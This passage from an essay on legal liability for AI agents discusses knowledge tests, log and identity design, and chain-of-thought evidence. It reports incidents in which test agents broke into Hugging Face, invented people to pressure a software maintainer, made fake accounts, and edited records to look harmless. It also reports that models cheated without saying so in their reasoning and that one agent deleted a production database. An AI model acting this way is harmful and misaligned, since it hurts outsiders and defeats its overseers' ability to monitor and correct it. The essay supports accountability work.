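If the court looked for a programmer in the shop's case, it would find nobody who had thought about 400. The developer trained a model on a vast amount of text and knew nothing of this database. The engineer who set up the agent asked it to prevent errors. If the court applied the test strictly, it would conclude that no one knew anything relevant, and a company could then avoid knowledge by leaving more to the model.

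A court could still apply the test by asking what people knew about a kind of action instead of a particular one, such as whether the person who granted the permission or the developer knew that agents sometimes change settings without checking them. The majority was willing to consider knowledge up to the time of the trade, which would help because companies keep learning about an agent after they install it. However, *Quoine* was about whether a mistake cancels a contract. The small traders would more likely sue for negligence, where it is enough that a company should have known.

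### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, models that two organisations were testing acted against outsiders without anyone's approval. Both organisations later published accounts of what went wrong.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to the police, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had done it during an internal test. Hugging Face had good records of what happened on its side, but the evidence about who was responsible was at OpenAI. If the agent had belonged to a company that kept poor logs or chose to stay silent, Hugging Face might still not know whose it was.

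Early accounts also contained mistakes. Hugging Face had to clarify that Modal, a cloud company whose service the agents had used, had not itself been hacked. One of Modal's customers had left an opening in its own program (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but at first gave no date, so outsiders had to wait for more details (Fortune, 24 July 2026).

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the post accompanying the 26 August report, OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred". One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious those signs were. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not been running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That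 estimate may be a little generous, since the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even so, these admissions are far more useful for deciding who should have prevented the break-in than a list of the agents' actions would be.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests a week after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, so in this case a human approver stopped a wrong action. AISI found no resulting harm.

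AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they looked impossible to solve by the intended route, and had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. But it added that an agent sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions, so the set-up doesn't fully explain what the models did.

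Its most useful admission is that AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A company that replaces signatures with recorded permissions could make the same mistake. Each permission probably needs to expire when the model changes, so that someone has to grant it again.

Neither organisation's account settles liability. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement makes a lawsuit less likely, but it is not a legal finding. OpenAI accepted fault as a company but did not name anyone who should have acted on the warnings in May.

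### Logs, identities and incident databases

A command log is much less useful for identifying who ran a command if the agent used someone else's credentials. Railway's system accepted the PocketOS command as it would have accepted one from an engineer or an automated script. From Railway's records alone, it would have looked as though PocketOS had deleted its own database.

Giving each agent its own identity would make its actions easier to attribute. Instead of using an engineer's password, the shop's agent would have a credential that identifies the agent, the person responsible for it and the task it is doing, and that expires after the task. European trading firms already have to know which algorithm and which trader are behind each order. Railway offers a roughly similar connection, in which the customer logs in, chooses which projects an agent may reach, and gives it a short-lived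 token. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection prevents an agent from "going rogue" is too strong.

An identity also helps only if the agent has to use it. In the worst of AISI's cases, the agent created several false accounts, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. When someone publicly challenged the first agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A company should therefore keep its logs somewhere the agent cannot write to, and compare them with records kept by the services the agent contacts.

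Public incident databases are useful for finding cases but weak evidence of fault. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers in the PocketOS case and PocketOS as the deployer. Its description mentions Railway's role, but the form has no obvious place for a cloud provider whose ordinary software made the damage worse. An automatic classification on the same page lists the main cause as "AI". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, omits Railway and the recovery of the data, and classifies PocketOS, which serves car rental firms, under real estate.

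### Reasoning that leaves things out

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than a confession because the model wrote it before the outcome was known. If the shop's agent had written "the database limit is unknown, so I will try 400", an investigator would have evidence that 400 was a guess.

OpenAI tested how well a monitor can detect problems in a model's behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did far better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, though they were not perfect. An investigator should therefore ask for the reasoning, but should not expect it to be complete.

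A model's reasoning can be an incomplete record of what it did. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that in some runs a model considered whether a step was cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder adds that when models admitted to an action, they often presented it as permitted. AISI used another model to find the cheating and may have missed some, so it treats its counts as minimums.

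Incidents may also become harder to investigate. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

If a model wrote that an action was probably forbidden and then took it, a court has strong evidence that the available information was enough to recognise the problem. But because visible reasoning leaves things out, the absence of any sign of trouble shows very little, and a developer shouldn't be able to rely on it to prove that its model made an innocent mistake.

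### What an investigator would need

To decide who should answer for the shop's outage, an investigator would want four kinds of evidence:

- a log of the agent's actions that the agent could not change;
- a history of its permissions, with the name of whoever granted each one and whether it was a default;
- the exact version of the model, with the instructions and files it had at the time;
- the warnings that each company had received, such as earlier failures or complaints from customers.

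With the model and its files, the investigator could repeat the night's work many times in a copy of the shop's system. This would reveal much more about causes than asking the model. Investigators could explain Knight Capital's trading disaster from its code because that program followed fixed rules. A language model may act differently each time, so the investigator would have to compare how often the error occurs under different conditions.

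Suppose the model chooses a limit above 300 in 120 of 200 runs. The investigator then adds the database's maximum to the logs, and the count falls to 4. Missing information was probably the main cause, and the company would have to explain why the agent could change a setting without it. The developer would still have to explain why its agent guessed instead of looking up the maximum. If the model went above 300 in 110 runs even with the maximum in the logs, the case against the developer would be much stronger. Neither result proves what caused the choice that night, but a civil court usually needs only to find one explanation more likely than not.

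AISI has used this method on its own incident. Its first report left open whether the agent had believed it was attacking real people. The October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is good evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, and the model's own explanation could not have provided that evidence.

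The permissions and warnings matter more for deciding who should have prevented the error, which repeated runs can't show. Railway's reply to the customer on 13 April and the signs OpenAI's team saw in May are the kind of evidence that would show what a company knew or should have known, which is also the Hawley–Murphy bill's test for developers.

Much of this evidence belongs to companies that may be defendants. A customer can't repeat a run on a model that the developer has withdrawn, and may never see another customer's complaint. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face incident, which should at least allow investigators to test it later. The disclosure duties in the EU's new product liability rules would not help the traders, because those rules don't cover their loss. A company that buys an agent could protect itself by writing similar duties into its contract,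 requiring the developer to keep each model version for a few years, preserve the logs after an incident, and let an independent expert repeat the run.
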